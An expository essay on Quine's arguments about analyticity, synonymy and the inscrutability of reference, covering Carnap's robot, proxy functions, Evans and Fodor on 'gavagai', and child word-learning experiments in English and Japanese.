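People react differently to someone who denies that 2 + 2 = 4 than to someone who denies that there have been black dogs. *In Defense of a Dogma* (Grice and Strawson, 1956) tried to illustrate this difference with two claims about a neighbour's three-year-old. If someone says that the child understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of logic, his listener will not believe him. But the listener would have to believe him if the child explained the theory correctly and answered questions about it. If he says that the child is an adult, and insists that he means it literally and that the child is not a freak, his listener will not understand him.

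Quine similarly thought that some sentences feel analytic because denying them leaves people bewildered about what the speaker could be talking about. He thought this bewilderment came in degrees and did not divide truths into those that depend on language and those that report on the world. Pigden argues in *Two Dogmatists* that the example of the child does not even show an impossibility. The child might be three Jovian years old, or might have grown up while travelling through time. If these stories make sense, the listener's failure to understand shows only that he had not thought of them.

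### A definition that takes other beliefs into account

Grice and Strawson were replying to an earlier essay, "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), in which Quine had argued that what counts for or against any sentence depends on which other sentences a person is prepared to keep. He had concluded that one could not define synonymy by listing the experiences that would confirm each sentence. Grice and Strawson thought this definition needed only a small change. Two statements would be synonymous if, given the same assumptions about the truth of other statements, the same experiences would confirm or disconfirm both to the same degree. They wanted to show that Quine's view of evidence left room for a definition of this kind, and did not claim to defend this one or to have made it precise.

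In *Word and Object*, Quine tried to prove that the change achieves nothing. He began by replacing "certain assumptions" with "every assumption".

1. Any set of assumptions can be combined into one sentence, *A*.
2. Confirming a sentence *S* on the assumption *A* is presumably the same as confirming the conditional "If *A*, then *S*".
3. So *S* and *T* are synonymous if, for every *A*, "If *A*, then *S*" and "If *A*, then *T*" are stimulus-synonymous.
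4. But if *S* and *T* are already stimulus-synonymous, so are these conditionals. The new definition therefore cannot separate any sentences that stimulus synonymy leaves together.

Step 4 fails for some pairs of sentences. On the literal definition, "There have been black dogs" and "There have never been black dogs" are stimulus-synonymous. Let *A* be "It is raining", and read "if" as logicians often do, so that "If *p*, then *q*" is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false. The speaker will always accept "If it is raining, there have been black dogs". He will reject "If it is raining, there have never been black dogs" when it is raining and accept it when it isn't. The two conditionals therefore have different stimulus meanings.

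Quine could avoid this by requiring the speaker to give the same verdict on both sentences after every stimulation, which is how he describes the match over a month. But sentences the speaker has no opinion on would still cause trouble. No brief experience would give the speaker a verdict on "The number of stars is even" or "The number of fish is even", so the two would match. Yet he would accept "If the number of stars is even, the number of stars is even" and have no verdict on "If the number of stars is even, the number of fish is even".

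Using the logician's "if" also makes assumptions much less informative than they could be. A speaker who is certain that there have been black dogs will accept every conditional of this kind that ends with "There have been black dogs", whatever the assumption. If he were asked instead to *suppose* that there had never been any dogs, he would give up that sentence but keep "2 + 2 = 4". This test seems closer to what Grice and Strawson had in mind, and it distinguishes the two sentences, which stimulus analyticity could not do.

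Their definition has other problems, though. Pigden considers the claims that an animal is a cordate (has a heart) and that it is a renate (has kidneys). On the assumption that all cordates are renates, whatever confirms the first claim also confirms the second, so the claims count as synonymous if only "certain assumptions" matter, while hardly any sentences will be synonymous if every assumption matters. For example, if "cordate" had become the name of a natural order of animals and surgeons could replace a heart with several small pumps, evidence that a patient was born a cordate would not show that he has a heart. Someone might object that "cordate" has changed its meaning in this example. Pigden answers that the definition was supposed to explain sameness of meaning, so its defenders cannot use that notion to decide which examples count.

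### Carnap's questions about imagined cases

Carnap (1955), in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, had already argued that a linguist can test claims about meaning by asking about imagined cases. His linguist studies one German speaker, Karl. She can work out the extension of "Pferd", the things the word applies to, by watching what Karl calls a "Pferd". Carnap wanted to show that she can also discover its intension, roughly the condition a thing must meet for Karl to apply the word to it.

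Suppose one linguist's dictionary translates "Pferd" as "horse" and another's as "horse or unicorn". There are no unicorns, so nothing Karl says about actual animals can decide between the two translations. But a linguist can show him a picture of a unicorn, or describe a horse-like animal with one horn on its forehead, and ask whether that would be a "Pferd". A no supports "horse", and a yes supports "horse or unicorn". Carnap concluded that the two entries were rival empirical hypotheses. He expected Karl to understand such questions, since people talk about dreams, fairy tales and plans they may never carry out.

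The linguist may also describe things that Karl believes the laws of nature rule out. In Carnap's account, two expressions are synonymous for a speaker at a given time if they have the same intension for that speaker, and a sentence is analytic if it holds in every possible case. Carnap cited questionnaires by the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess, who had asked people whether they could imagine circumstances in which they would accept one sentence and reject another.

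This method can separate the expert's two nickel sentences. If the linguist only shows him the odd coin, he calls it a fake, but if she asks him to suppose that the mint had issued it, he may well agree that it would be an Indian nickel and not a buffalo nickel. Questions about an island without rabbit-flies would work the same way.

Carnap used a robot to show that nothing in this procedure depends on a private mental life. The robot looks at an object or reads a description of one, receives a word, and answers yes or no to whether the word applies, or abstains. An investigator can test it by giving it objects and descriptions. If she has its blueprint, she can also calculate its answers from the laws of physics, as an engineer could calculate a car's acceleration from its engine instead of driving it. Carnap thought the blueprint was more powerful because it could give a general answer,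 while tests give only samples. In his example, the investigator cannot calculate how the robot would respond to liquid iron at 60°F, because her calculation assumes that the robot's own iron parts are solid at that temperature, but she can calculate its response to a card describing such iron. Allen carried out a version of this test on a large language model in *Carnap's Robot Redux*.

Decock thinks Carnap's renewed interest in intensions must have looked to Quine like a step towards treating meanings as mental entities. Carnap's robot is a good answer to that suspicion. But the blueprint only gives the investigator a better way to find out what the robot would answer, so it doesn't add a new kind of fact about meaning beyond the robot's dispositions.

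Quine said that his own linguist would ask about imagined cases to estimate stimulus meanings quickly, once she knew enough of the language. But he pointed out that someone has to decide which descriptions to allow, since a description meant to test "unicorn" would be useless if it contained that word. Carnap had mentioned variations in size, shape and colour, and Quine regarded stimulus meaning as a stricter version of the same idea. He also preferred to have the linguist judge what the speaker would do, whereas Carnap left that judgement to the speaker.

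This reply works for the unicorn, because a picture of a unicorn is itself a stimulation, but not for the nickel, because no brief glimpse of a coin can show that the mint issued it. The linguist could ask whether the mint issued the coin only after translating words like "mint" and "issued".

Carnap also accepted that his questions would often get unclear answers. Karl has probably never considered whether he would call a creature halfway between a man and a lion a "Mensch", the German word for a human being. The oldest chemistry books listed many properties of sulphuric acid without indicating which ones defined it, so a reader could not tell from the book alone which statements were analytic for its author. Carnap believed that scientists were gradually settling such matters by explicit convention, as when they came to define a compound by its molecular formula. Quine argued from the example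 of "momentum" that theoretical language usually works without any division between statements that define a term and the rest.

Quine thought that Carnap had also overlooked the gap between accepting "Rabbit" as a sentence and applying the word "rabbit" to particular objects.

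## Can verbal behaviour settle what a word refers to?

Quine marked the difference between the sentence "Rabbit" and the word "rabbit" by giving only the sentence a capital letter. He thought Bertrand Russell, like Carnap, had overlooked this difference, because Russell treated the simplest words as one-word sentences.

Suppose the linguist has established that "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have roughly the same stimulus meaning. Quine listed five things that the word "gavagai" might refer to:

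- rabbits, the animals that last for years
- rabbit stages, which are brief stretches of a rabbit's life, such as this rabbit during the past second
- undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear or a paw that is still on the animal
- the fusion of all rabbits, a single scattered object that consists of every rabbit there is, much as an archipelago consists of islands
- rabbithood, the abstract feature that all rabbits share

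The sentence "Gavagai" would have the same stimulus meaning whether the word referred to rabbits, stages of rabbits, parts of rabbits, the fusion of all rabbits, or rabbithood. Anyone who sees a rabbit also sees a stage of it, some of its parts and a piece of the fusion, and is looking at a place where rabbithood appears. If "gavagai" refers to the fusion or to rabbithood, it names one thing, so stimulus meaning does not even determine whether the word is a name or a general term like "rabbit". Quine also made this point starting from a name, that of a dean called Bernard J. Ortcutt, which has the same stimulus meaning as a general term for the dean's stages or for the parts of his body.

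The linguist can still translate the sentence "Gavagai" as saying that a rabbit is there. A language may have a good translation of "for the sake of" without a word for "sake", and it may also have a way to report rabbits without a word that applies to them. When she concludes that a gavagai is a whole, lasting rabbit, she assumes that the speakers, like her, have a short word for rabbits but none for their stages or parts. Psychologists have since argued that children approach new nouns with a similar preference. Quine asked whether anything in the speakers' behaviour could support the linguist's assumption.

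### Pointing and asking

If the linguist points at a rabbit, she also points at a stage of the rabbit, an undetached part of it and a piece of the fusion of all rabbits. Sweeping her hand around the whole animal doesn't help, because the gesture also takes in all its parts and lasts through a series of stages. Quine concluded that pointing alone cannot distinguish between any candidate referents that stimulus meaning does not already distinguish.

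The linguist could point twice and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" If she points to a rabbit's ear and then to its tail, and the speaker says yes, his answer seems to show that a gavagai is a whole rabbit, since the ear and tail are different parts of the same one. If she points to a single rabbit in the morning and again in the evening, another yes seems to rule out the possibility that a gavagai is a brief stage in a rabbit's life.

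But the linguist has to ask in the speaker's language, so she must already have decided which expression means "is the same as". Her colleague could translate that expression as "is part of the same rabbit as". On his translation, she asked whether the ear and the tail were parts of the same rabbit, and the speaker correctly said yes. If she had pointed to the ears of two different rabbits, the speaker would have said no, which is correct on both translations. Quine's own example concerned stages. A translator who takes "gavagai" to mean "rabbit stage" can translate the supposed words for "are the same" as "are stages of the same animal", and the morning and evening answers then fit his translation as well as the linguist's.

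Counting does not settle what "gavagai" refers to either. The speaker looks at two rabbits and says there are two gavagai, although he can see dozens of rabbit parts. The colleague can translate the remark as "There are undetached rabbit parts here that belong to two different rabbits, and none that belong to a third." He has to adjust his translations of numerals and plural endings to match his translation of "same", but every adjustment follows the same pattern. Someone who takes "gavagai" as a name for rabbithood could similarly translate the question about sameness as "Does the same animal display rabbithood here and there?"

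English speakers pick out objects and keep track of them with devices that work together, including articles, pronouns, plurals, the "is" of "That is a rabbit" and the "is" of identity. Quine's linguist has to find equivalents for all of them at once, and she can make up for a change in how she translates one by changing how she translates another. Quine thought the speakers of the language she is translating might even manage without anything closely resembling these devices, since the idea of a term that applies to objects was itself "provincial to our culture".

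Quine accepted that experiments can show which stimulations a person or animal finds alike, for instance by training it to respond to one and seeing which others get the response. But two rabbits can look exactly alike, so these experiments don't tell the linguist whether a speaker is counting one thing or two. Some behaviour does seem to show this. A farmer who lends out a goat and refuses an identical-looking one in return clearly cares about more than resemblance. Even so, a translator who takes the farmer's word for "goat" to refer to stages of goats can describe him as insisting on a later stage of the same goat.

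Within English, Quine could add a test to separate "bachelor" from "part of a bachelor". Two terms are stimulus-synonymous for a speaker if "All *F*s are *G*s and vice versa" is stimulus-analytic for him, meaning that no brief experience would make him reject it. "Bachelor" and "unmarried man" pass this test, but "bachelor" and "part of a bachelor" fail because a bachelor's elbow is not a bachelor. The test requires knowing how to translate "all" and "are", so it can't help with a language in which those translations are also in doubt.

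The linguist could find a behavioural test for a different construction, which Quine wrote as "*F* pars *G*". Speakers accept it if whatever would prompt them to assent to *F* would also prompt them to assent to *G*, and whatever would prompt dissent from *G* would also prompt dissent from *F*. It means roughly that every *F* is part of the fusion of all the *G*s. This holds equally well whether "gavagai" applies to rabbits, their stages or their parts, so she can test for it without first deciding which.

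### Five oxen

In his 1968 lectures "Ontological Relativity", Quine gave an example from an actual language. Japanese speakers usually count things using words called classifiers. The phrase 五頭の牛 (*gotō no ushi*), "five oxen", contains the numeral for five, a classifier for animals and a word for oxen. Pencils and chopsticks take a different classifier, used for long, thin things.

On one analysis of the Japanese phrase for "five oxen", the classifier combines with the numeral to form a special version of "five" for counting animals, and *ushi* applies to individual oxen. On the other, the classifier belongs with the noun. *Ushi* is then a mass term for a kind of stuff, like "wood" or "water", and the classifier divides that stuff into countable units, as "head of" does in "five head of cattle". The whole phrase means "five oxen" on both analyses, but they differ on what *ushi* refers to.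 Quine held that both fit everything Japanese speakers say and that neither is right or wrong.

飯田 (Takashi Iida), in *日本語と言語哲学* ("Japanese and the Philosophy of Language"), reports that Quine's discussion led to the hypothesis that all Japanese nouns are mass nouns. He argues that the expressions Japanese speakers use with numerals show this hypothesis to be wrong. If so, Quine was too quick to say that nothing could favour one analysis of *ushi* over the other, because the rest of the language provides evidence that the single phrase does not. Quine could reply that a determined grammarian would find further adjustments elsewhere, but he would then need to produce them. The example of the oxen shows only that one phrase has two workable analyses.

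### Exchanging every object for another

Quine later relied on a more general argument that doesn't depend on parts or stages. It uses a proxy function, a rule that pairs each object with exactly one other thing, its proxy, and never gives two objects the same proxy. For example, the rule might pair each physical object with the rest of the universe, so that the proxy of a cat called Tabitha is the universe minus Tabitha. We can then reinterpret the whole language so that, for instance, "Tabitha" refers to the universe minus Tabitha and "is a cat" applies to whatever is the universe minus a cat. "Tabitha is a cat" is still true, and so is every other sentence that was true before.

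A world containing only a rabbit, a dog and a stone is small enough to check completely. The language has two names, "Flora" for the rabbit and "Rex" for the dog, and two predicates, "is an animal" and "is white". The rabbit and the stone are white and the dog is not. Let the proxy of the rabbit be the dog, the proxy of the dog be the stone, and the proxy of the stone be the rabbit. Each name now refers to the proxy of the object it used to name, and each predicate applies to the proxies of the objects it used to apply to.

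| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Flora" | the rabbit | the dog |
| "Rex" | the dog | the stone |
| "is an animal" | the rabbit and the dog | the dog and the stone |
| "is white" | the rabbit and the stone | the dog and the rabbit |

On the new interpretation, "is an animal" applies to a stone and "is white" applies to a dog that isn't white. Yet no sentence changes its truth value:

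| Sentence | Ordinary interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Flora is an animal" | True | True |
| "Rex is an animal" | True | True |
| "Flora is white" | True | True |
| "Rex is white" | False | False |
| "Flora is Rex" | False | False |
| "Something white is not an animal" | True, because of the stone | True, because of the rabbit |

The same reasoning works for any number of objects. Call the proxy function *f*, and suppose a name *a* originally referred to an object *o*.

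1. On the new interpretation, *a* refers to *f*(*o*), and a predicate *P* applies to the proxies of the things that used to be *P*. No two objects share a proxy, so *f*(*o*) is one of those proxies exactly when *o* used to be *P*. "*a* is *P*" therefore keeps its truth value.
2. A predicate that relates two things, such as "chases", now applies to the proxies of each pair it used to apply to, so sentences that contain it also keep their truth values.
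3. The truth of a compound with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth of its parts, so it cannot change either.
4. The new interpretation is about all the proxies and nothing else. Something satisfies a condition on the new interpretation exactly when something satisfied it on the old one, and the same holds for "everything".

A translator who uses proxies doesn't have to retranslate "same", because proxies match the original objects one for one and questions about how many there are get the same answers as before. The translator who favoured rabbit parts did have to retranslate it, because a rabbit has many parts and he had to group them by rabbit to get the right answers about sameness and number.

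Sentences also keep their ties to stimulation, since people say "There's a rabbit" when they glimpse a rabbit, whatever "rabbit" refers to. Quine inferred that the evidence for a theory depends on its observation sentences and on how the rest of the theory connects with them, and that the objects serve only as neutral nodes in that structure. The strengthened Löwenheim–Skolem theorem allows an even more drastic reinterpretation. Any theory that can be stated in a finite number of axioms in standard logical notation can be reinterpreted so that the same sentences are true but are only about the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

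### Cats and cherries

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam gave a similar argument that extends to other possible circumstances. The table for Flora and Rex covers only how things are, but a linguist who studies dispositions also wants to know what speakers would accept if things were different. Putnam showed that this further information need not rule out the strange interpretations.

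Putnam's example is "A cat is on a mat". Suppose "cat" and "mat" apply to different things in different circumstances. If a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, as in the actual world, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to trees. If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words apply to cats and mats. If no cat is on a mat, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to quarks, and the sentence is false because no cherry is ever on a quark. The sentence is therefore true in exactly the same circumstances as on the ordinary interpretation, although "cat" refers to cherries in the actual world. Putnam proved that every sentence of a language could keep its truth conditions under a reinterpretation of this general kind.

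These results do not take causes into account. Cats cause people to say "cat", and cherries generally do not. Williams (2007) points out in *Gavagai again* that anyone who thinks "London" might refer to the star Betelgeuse must either deny that such causal links play a substantial part in fixing reference or find a way round them. One way is to argue that a theory about causes is only more words, so "causes" also needs interpreting and can be interpreted just as strangely. The philosopher David Lewis answered that the causal links themselves would fix reference, whether or not anyone had a theory about them. Quine's rabbit stages and rabbit parts are harder to exclude in this way, because they are wherever rabbits are and, as Williams notes, an utterance causally linked to a rabbit is usually linked to its stages and parts as well.

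The example with Flora and Rex also avoids words like "this" and "I", whose reference depends on who is speaking and what is nearby. A translator can extend the method to such a word by finding what it would ordinarily refer to and then taking its proxy. When someone points at the rabbit and says "This is white", "this" refers to the dog on the new interpretation, and the sentence is true on both interpretations. Quine compared such cases to pointing at a fuel gauge to show that there is petrol in the tank. But the person who points at the gauge has learned how it is connected to the tank, whereas people can use "this" without having heard of the proxy function. The listener looks where the speaker points and sees the rabbit. To apply the new interpretation, the translator has to do the same and then add a step that explains nothing about what the speaker or listener does. This seems a good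 reason to prefer the ordinary interpretation, though a defender of Quine could say it shows only that the ordinary interpretation is more convenient.

### What one's own words refer to

The argument from proxies seems to apply to the person who makes it. Quine insisted that his own word "rabbit" referred to rabbits, but it is hard to see how he could be sure of this if nothing settles whether a neighbour's "rabbit" refers to rabbits or to something else.

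George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, imagines a man called Smith who speaks English and has all the same dispositions to use it as Quine. Quine held that only public evidence bears on what words refer to, so he has no private access to what his own words refer to. Yet he would say that one could correctly take Smith's "rabbit" to refer to cabbages, and that his own refers to rabbits.

On George's account, Quine avoids a contradiction because he doesn't think of reference as a relation in nature, like fatherhood. When Quine says that Smith's "rabbit" refers to rabbits, he means only that a good manual translates Smith's word as his own word "rabbit". If another good manual translates it as "cabbage", it makes no sense to ask whether Smith is really talking about rabbits or cabbages. But Quine doesn't need a manual for the language he is using. In that language, it is trivial that "rabbit"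 refers to rabbits and that "London" denotes London, to which Quine added "(whatever that is)". If he imagines himself as Smith, trying to translate the words of a philosopher called Quine, he is then unsure about someone else's words.

George also distinguishes two easily confused claims, that reference is relative and that it is indeterminate. Reference is relative if what another person's words refer to depends on how one translates them. It is indeterminate if more than one translation is correct. Someone could accept that reference is relative and still believe that only one translation is correct.

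George's account removes the paradox but makes the argument from proxies depend heavily on Quine's view of reference. If reference were a relation like fatherhood, two interpretations that fit all the evidence would show only that observers could not tell which was true. Quine believed the same of rival theories of nature. The permutation therefore gives no reason, independent of his view of reference, to think that there is no fact about what a word refers to. Even philosophers sympathetic to Quine doubt the conclusions he drew from the argument. Kemp (2019), in *In Favor of the Classical Quine on Ontology*, argues that ontological relativity was a mistake by Quine's own principles, and that the basic commitments of his philosophy support his earlier account of what exists, in *Word and Object*.

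### "White gavagai"

The proxy argument has a proof, but Quine only assumed that a translator could make the adjustments needed for rabbit parts and rabbit stages. In "Identity and Predication" (1975), Gareth Evans tested this assumption by examining how words combine.

Quine later used a similar combination to explain why people talk about objects at all. "A white cat is facing a dog and bristling" requires the same cat to be white, face the dog and bristle, not just for these features to appear in the same scene. Speakers who accept "White" and "Gavagai" in front of a brown rabbit on snow may therefore reject "White gavagai". Evans argued that such answers are evidence of what "gavagai" divides the world into, because explaining them requires saying what must be white, and how much of it, for speakers to accept "White gavagai".

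In Williams's account, Evans asked what "white" could apply to if "gavagai" applied to undetached rabbit parts. The table compares three proposals with what speakers would say. Speakers accept "White gavagai" for an all-white rabbit, reject it for a brown rabbit with one white foot, and accept "White house" for a white house.

| "White" applies to | All-white rabbit | Brown rabbit with a white foot | White house |
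|---|---|---|---|
| White things | Yes | Yes (wrong) | Yes |
| Parts of white rabbits | Yes | No | No (wrong) |
| Parts of white things | Yes | Yes (wrong) | Yes |

The first proposal fails because the brown rabbit's foot is both white and a rabbit part. The second works for rabbits but makes "White house" false, since no house is part of a rabbit. The third fails because the foot is a white thing, so its toes are parts of a white thing.

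A translator might try a less natural proposal, on which "white" applies to a rabbit part if the whole rabbit is white, and to anything else if that thing is white. This gives the right answer in all three cases. But if the speakers also have a word for feet, they will say "White foot" when they see the brown rabbit's white foot, and the proposal makes this false because the whole rabbit isn't white.

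Quine's rules for translation do allow a way around this problem, because a manual can translate a word differently in different contexts. It might translate "white" as "part of a white rabbit" beside "gavagai" and as "white" beside "foot" or "house". The manual would then need further rules for a sentence such as "The house and the gavagai are both white", in which one word describes both. It would also need to treat "brown", "wet" and "heavy" similarly. A translator could presumably write these rules, but they would always follow the boundaries of whole rabbits.

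Jerry Fodor (1993) raised a related problem about nouns. On the ordinary interpretation of "rabbit" and "ear", nothing is both a rabbit and an ear. But if "rabbit" applies to undetached rabbit parts, it applies to the ear of a living rabbit, and "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" is true. Williams thinks the difficulty is serious because "ear" can hardly fail to apply to some rabbit parts, and any overlap makes the sentence true.

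Fodor himself was concerned with sentences such as "*A* is an ear and *A* is a rabbit". These are particularly awkward for Quine because the "and" joins two complete sentences, and he held that a linguist can work out what such a word means from assent and dissent. She therefore can't reinterpret "and" to avoid the problem. If *A* is an ear, "*A* is a rabbit" must be false, although every part of *A* is an undetached part of a rabbit.

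### Whether the alternatives can be repaired

Williams tried to put Quine's case in its strongest form by writing out the rival interpretations in full for a substantial fragment of English. For the parts interpretation, he took "rabbit" to apply to parts so small that they have no parts of their own, which he called dots. A dot in a rabbit's nose has a "counterpart" in the tail, which is another dot in the same rabbit. Sentences are true or false at a place as well as at a time, so a dot can be white in one place and brown in another if it has white counterparts in the first and brown ones in the second.

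This provides a uniform way to handle "white gavagai". The phrase could require a dot to have white counterparts all over the rabbit, and no dot in the brown rabbit with a white foot meets that condition. "White house" could work in the same way with the dots in a house. For "white foot", however, the relevant counterparts must be limited to the foot. Williams mentions the possibility that each noun has its own counterpart relation, so that a dot in the foot has one set of counterparts when the speaker is talking about rabbits and another when he is talking about feet.

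Fodor's example would require a more complex interpretation, because a single dot in the ear belongs to both a rabbit and an ear. The name *A* would have to be paired with a boundary, and "*A* is a rabbit" would have to mean that the boundary encloses a whole rabbit. This might give the right answers, but it is hard to see how the speakers would still be talking about parts. Each interpreted sentence would mention a dot, but its truth would depend on the outline of a whole rabbit or a whole ear.

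The stages interpretation is easier to defend. Evans objected that it could not account for tense. He argued that if "is running" is true of one stage of a rabbit, it would have to be true of every stage, or else "A rabbit was running" could be true when the rabbit no longer existed. Mark Richard and Crispin Wright both replied in 1997, and Williams finds their replies convincing. He explains that Evans confused two meanings of the sentence. It can mean that there used to be a running rabbit, which may be true after the rabbit has died. It can also mean that some present rabbit was running earlier, which is true only if a present stage has a past counterpart that was running. If a rabbit ran on Monday and sits still on Tuesday, its Tuesday stage is not running but *was* running, as people would say.

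A rabbit that spends Tuesday in a hutch has infinitely many momentary stages there, but the translator can still count rabbits by treating stages as one rabbit if they are counterparts of each other. If one rabbit occupied the hutch in the morning and another replaced it in the afternoon, the count is two, although the hutch never held more than one at a time. Williams does not think that this clearly gives "same" a new meaning, since it groups together exactly those stages that speakers would say are, were or will be the same rabbit.

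Williams had to revise the stages interpretation to handle some sentences. "John read *War and Peace* yesterday" is true only if John read the whole book within the day. It is not enough that he was reading it at some moment or that he finished the last page. Because a momentary stage of John cannot read a novel, Williams allowed verbs like "read" to apply to a stage relative to an interval of time. He left the interpretation of "is a rabbit" unchanged. A translator who interpreted the words as referring to lasting people and rabbits would also need intervals, so the revision does not count against stages in particular.

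Williams does not think anyone can prove that these interpretations agree on the truth of every sentence, as one can for permutations. Each extension to more of the language has to pass its own tests. The interpretations also need additional relations. Stages require one that links different times in the life of one rabbit, and dots require a further one that links different places in its body. Williams points out that everyone needs some account of what unites the stages of a lasting object, so the first relation may not add much.

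Evans thought that a theory of meaning should be simple, and should therefore take words to divide the world into things whose boundaries speakers notice and respond to. By that standard "gavagai" refers to rabbits. Quine also wanted simple translation manuals, but he regarded simplicity as a reason to use a manual, not as evidence that its rivals were false. Evans and Fodor do show that a translator cannot replace "rabbit" with "undetached rabbit part" and leave the other words alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the parts translation as fitting all the evidence of verbal behaviour, but it fits, if at all, only after extensive changes to the translation of other words.

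Even the English word "rabbit" might refer to stages. Theodore Sider and Katherine Hawley have argued, for reasons unrelated to radical translation, that ordinary objects such as candles and rabbits *are* momentary stages, which persist by having counterparts at other times. Their opponents think that rabbits are extended through time. If a linguist watched members of both groups at a rabbit hutch and asked only how many rabbits there were and whether one was the rabbit she had seen yesterday, she would have no reason to suspect that they disagreed.

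## Do children's learning biases answer Quine?

A child who hears "rabbit" as an animal runs past could take the word to mean an animal, an ear, the colour white or running away. Psychologists often use "Quine's problem" or "the gavagai problem" to name the question of how a child settles on one meaning when endlessly many would fit the scene. Many of them answer that children have biases that favour some meanings over others.

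Blythe, Smith and Smith (2014), in *Word learning under infinite uncertainty*, point out that Quine never said a word had infinitely many possible meanings. On their reading, he was more concerned with meanings that always apply to the same stimuli, such as rabbits and undetached rabbit parts. Psychologists who study learning biases assume that the adults' word has a definite meaning and ask how the child finds it, whereas Quine denied that any fact settles which of these meanings is right. To answer him, a learning bias would have to help make "rabbit" refer to whole rabbits, and not just explain why children think it does.

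### One name for each thing

The psychologist Ellen Markman and her colleagues proposed that children make two assumptions about new words. The whole-object assumption is that a new word names a whole thing, not its colour, its material or one of its parts. The mutual exclusivity assumption is that each thing has only one name. The second assumption can correct the first. For example, a child who already knows "rabbit" has a reason not to take "ear" as another name for the rabbit when someone uses the word for the animal's ear.

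*The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity* summarises experiments from 1988 in which Markman and Wachtel showed three-year-olds a familiar object and an unfamiliar one and asked for "the x", where *x* was a nonsense word. The children usually chose the unfamiliar object. When only a familiar object was present, they tended to take the new word as a name for one of its parts or properties.

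Later work supports the finding but complicates the explanation. *Bootstrapping the early lexicon* points out that the object without a name is also nearly always the newer one, so children may simply be drawn to novelty. Grassmann, Schulze and Tomasello (2015), in *Children's level of word knowledge predicts their exclusion of familiar objects*, tested 66 German-speaking children aged two to four and concluded that how well a child knows the familiar object's name matters. The bias may also do little for memory. Bredemann and Vlach (2021), in *Where's the Advantage?*, found that 39 preschoolers and 24 adults used it to choose an object but remembered words learned this way no better than others. A second experiment with 85 preschoolers gave the same result.

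Mutual exclusivity seems to count against a translator who takes "rabbit" to refer to undetached rabbit parts because, as Fodor argues, a rabbit's ear would then have two names, "ear" and "rabbit". But the translator can restate the children's assumption as the claim that no two words apply to exactly the same parts. This allows "rabbit" to apply to every part of a rabbit and "ear" to only some of them. The translator would still expect a child to apply a new word to an unfamiliar object, or to a part of a familiar one if nothing else was present.

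### Objects and substances

Quine also had a theory about how children learn, which experiments can test more directly. He suggested that a child's first words work rather like "water", and that the child learns to talk about separate objects by mastering the grammar of "a", "another" and plural endings. English uses this grammar for count nouns, such as "cup", but not for mass nouns, such as "sand".

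In *Ontological categories guide young children's inductions of word meaning*, Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991) tested children who had barely begun to learn that grammar. An experimenter showed a child a T-shaped metal plumbing fixture, called it "my blicket", and asked the child to choose the blicket from a plastic T and several loose pieces of metal. In other trials, the experimenter gave a name to a substance such as hand cream or hair gel. The child then chose between the same substance in a different number of piles and another substance arranged like the original.

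In the first experiment, 24 two-year-olds mostly matched objects by shape and number, and substances by what they were made of. But the objects had striking shapes and the substances lay in plain piles, so the children might just have noticed whatever stood out. The second experiment therefore used simple objects, such as wax pancakes and wooden pyramids, and arranged the substances in elaborate shapes. A new group of 24 two-year-olds matched the original's shape and number in 89% of choices when it was an object, but in only 32% when it was a substance. For 24 children about six months older, the figures were 91% and 16%.

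The results did not depend on grammar. Children who heard "a blicket" or "some stad" did no better than those who heard "my blicket" or "my stad", and the two-year-olds' scores were unrelated to their use of count and mass nouns in speech. A third experiment tested whether children simply prefer whole objects. Twelve two-year-olds chose something to play with without hearing any names, and they picked the whole object 65% of the time. This preference is too weak to explain the 89%.

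These experiments are good evidence against Quine's theory that children learn to distinguish objects from substances by learning grammar. They also suggest that the children were not matching by shape alone. When children in an earlier study by Soja chose between an object of the same shape and an intact object of the same material, they picked the matching shape only 73% of the time. Soja and colleagues concluded that children rejected the loose pieces so firmly because a heap of pieces could not be an object of the right kind.

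Other psychologists argued that young children take object words to refer to things of a certain shape. Cimpian and Markman, in *The Absence of a Shape Bias in Children's Word Learning*, replied that the usual tests produced this result because they used simple objects shown without context. In their six experiments, the preference for shape disappeared when, for example, the objects were more complex or appeared in context. Experiments can help resolve this dispute because the two sides expect children to make different choices.

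### English and Japanese

Japanese grammar does not mark the distinction English makes between "a cup" and "some sand". If children needed such grammar to tell objects from substances, those learning Japanese should have trouble doing so. To check this, Imai and Gentner (1997) repeated the test in *A cross-linguistic study of early word meaning* with English and Japanese speakers aged two, two and a half, and four, as well as adults. They used complex objects such as a wooden whisk, simple objects such as a kidney-shaped piece of wax, and substances such as sand in an S-shape. Each person learned a name for one item and then chose between an item of the same shape and one of the same material.

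From the age of two, speakers of both languages treated complex objects differently from substances. But for the wax kidney and similar objects, English speakers usually chose the same shape, Japanese adults usually chose the same material, and Japanese children chose each about equally often. For substances, Japanese speakers chose the same material, but English speakers showed no clear preference, a weaker result than Soja and colleagues had found.

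In *Language-Relative Construal of Individuation Constrained by Universal Ontology*, Imai and Mazuka (2007) used the same objects and substances but did not name them. They asked 14 four-year-olds and 15 adults in each language group which item was the same as the original. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the original's shape.

| Original item | English-speaking children | Japanese-speaking children | English-speaking adults | Japanese-speaking adults |
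|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex object | 57% | 63% | 95% | 80% |
| Simple object | 45% | 30% | 73% | 27% |
| Substance | 32% | 9% | 50% | 17% |

Imai and Mazuka conceded that the Japanese children in the 1997 study might have matched whichever feature stood out. To test this, they let 28 Japanese four-year-olds choose more than one item. A child who was just noticing similarities could choose both the item with the same shape and the one made of the same material, although no ordinary word covers both. Children who had heard a name for the original chose both in 4% of trials, compared with 32% for those who had not. Hearing a name seems to make children look for a single kind of thing.

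In *Words as Windows to Thought*, Barner, Li and Snedeker (2010) argue that the language groups do not perceive objects differently. Most English nouns are count nouns, so a child who hears "the blicket" can guess that "blicket" is a count noun too. Barner and colleagues report that people who spoke both Mandarin and English matched items by shape more often when tested in English, and that English, Mandarin and Japanese speakers gave similar ratings of how object-like various items were. The adults in Imai and Mazuka's study did differ even without hearing a new name, but they still received their instructions in English or Japanese.

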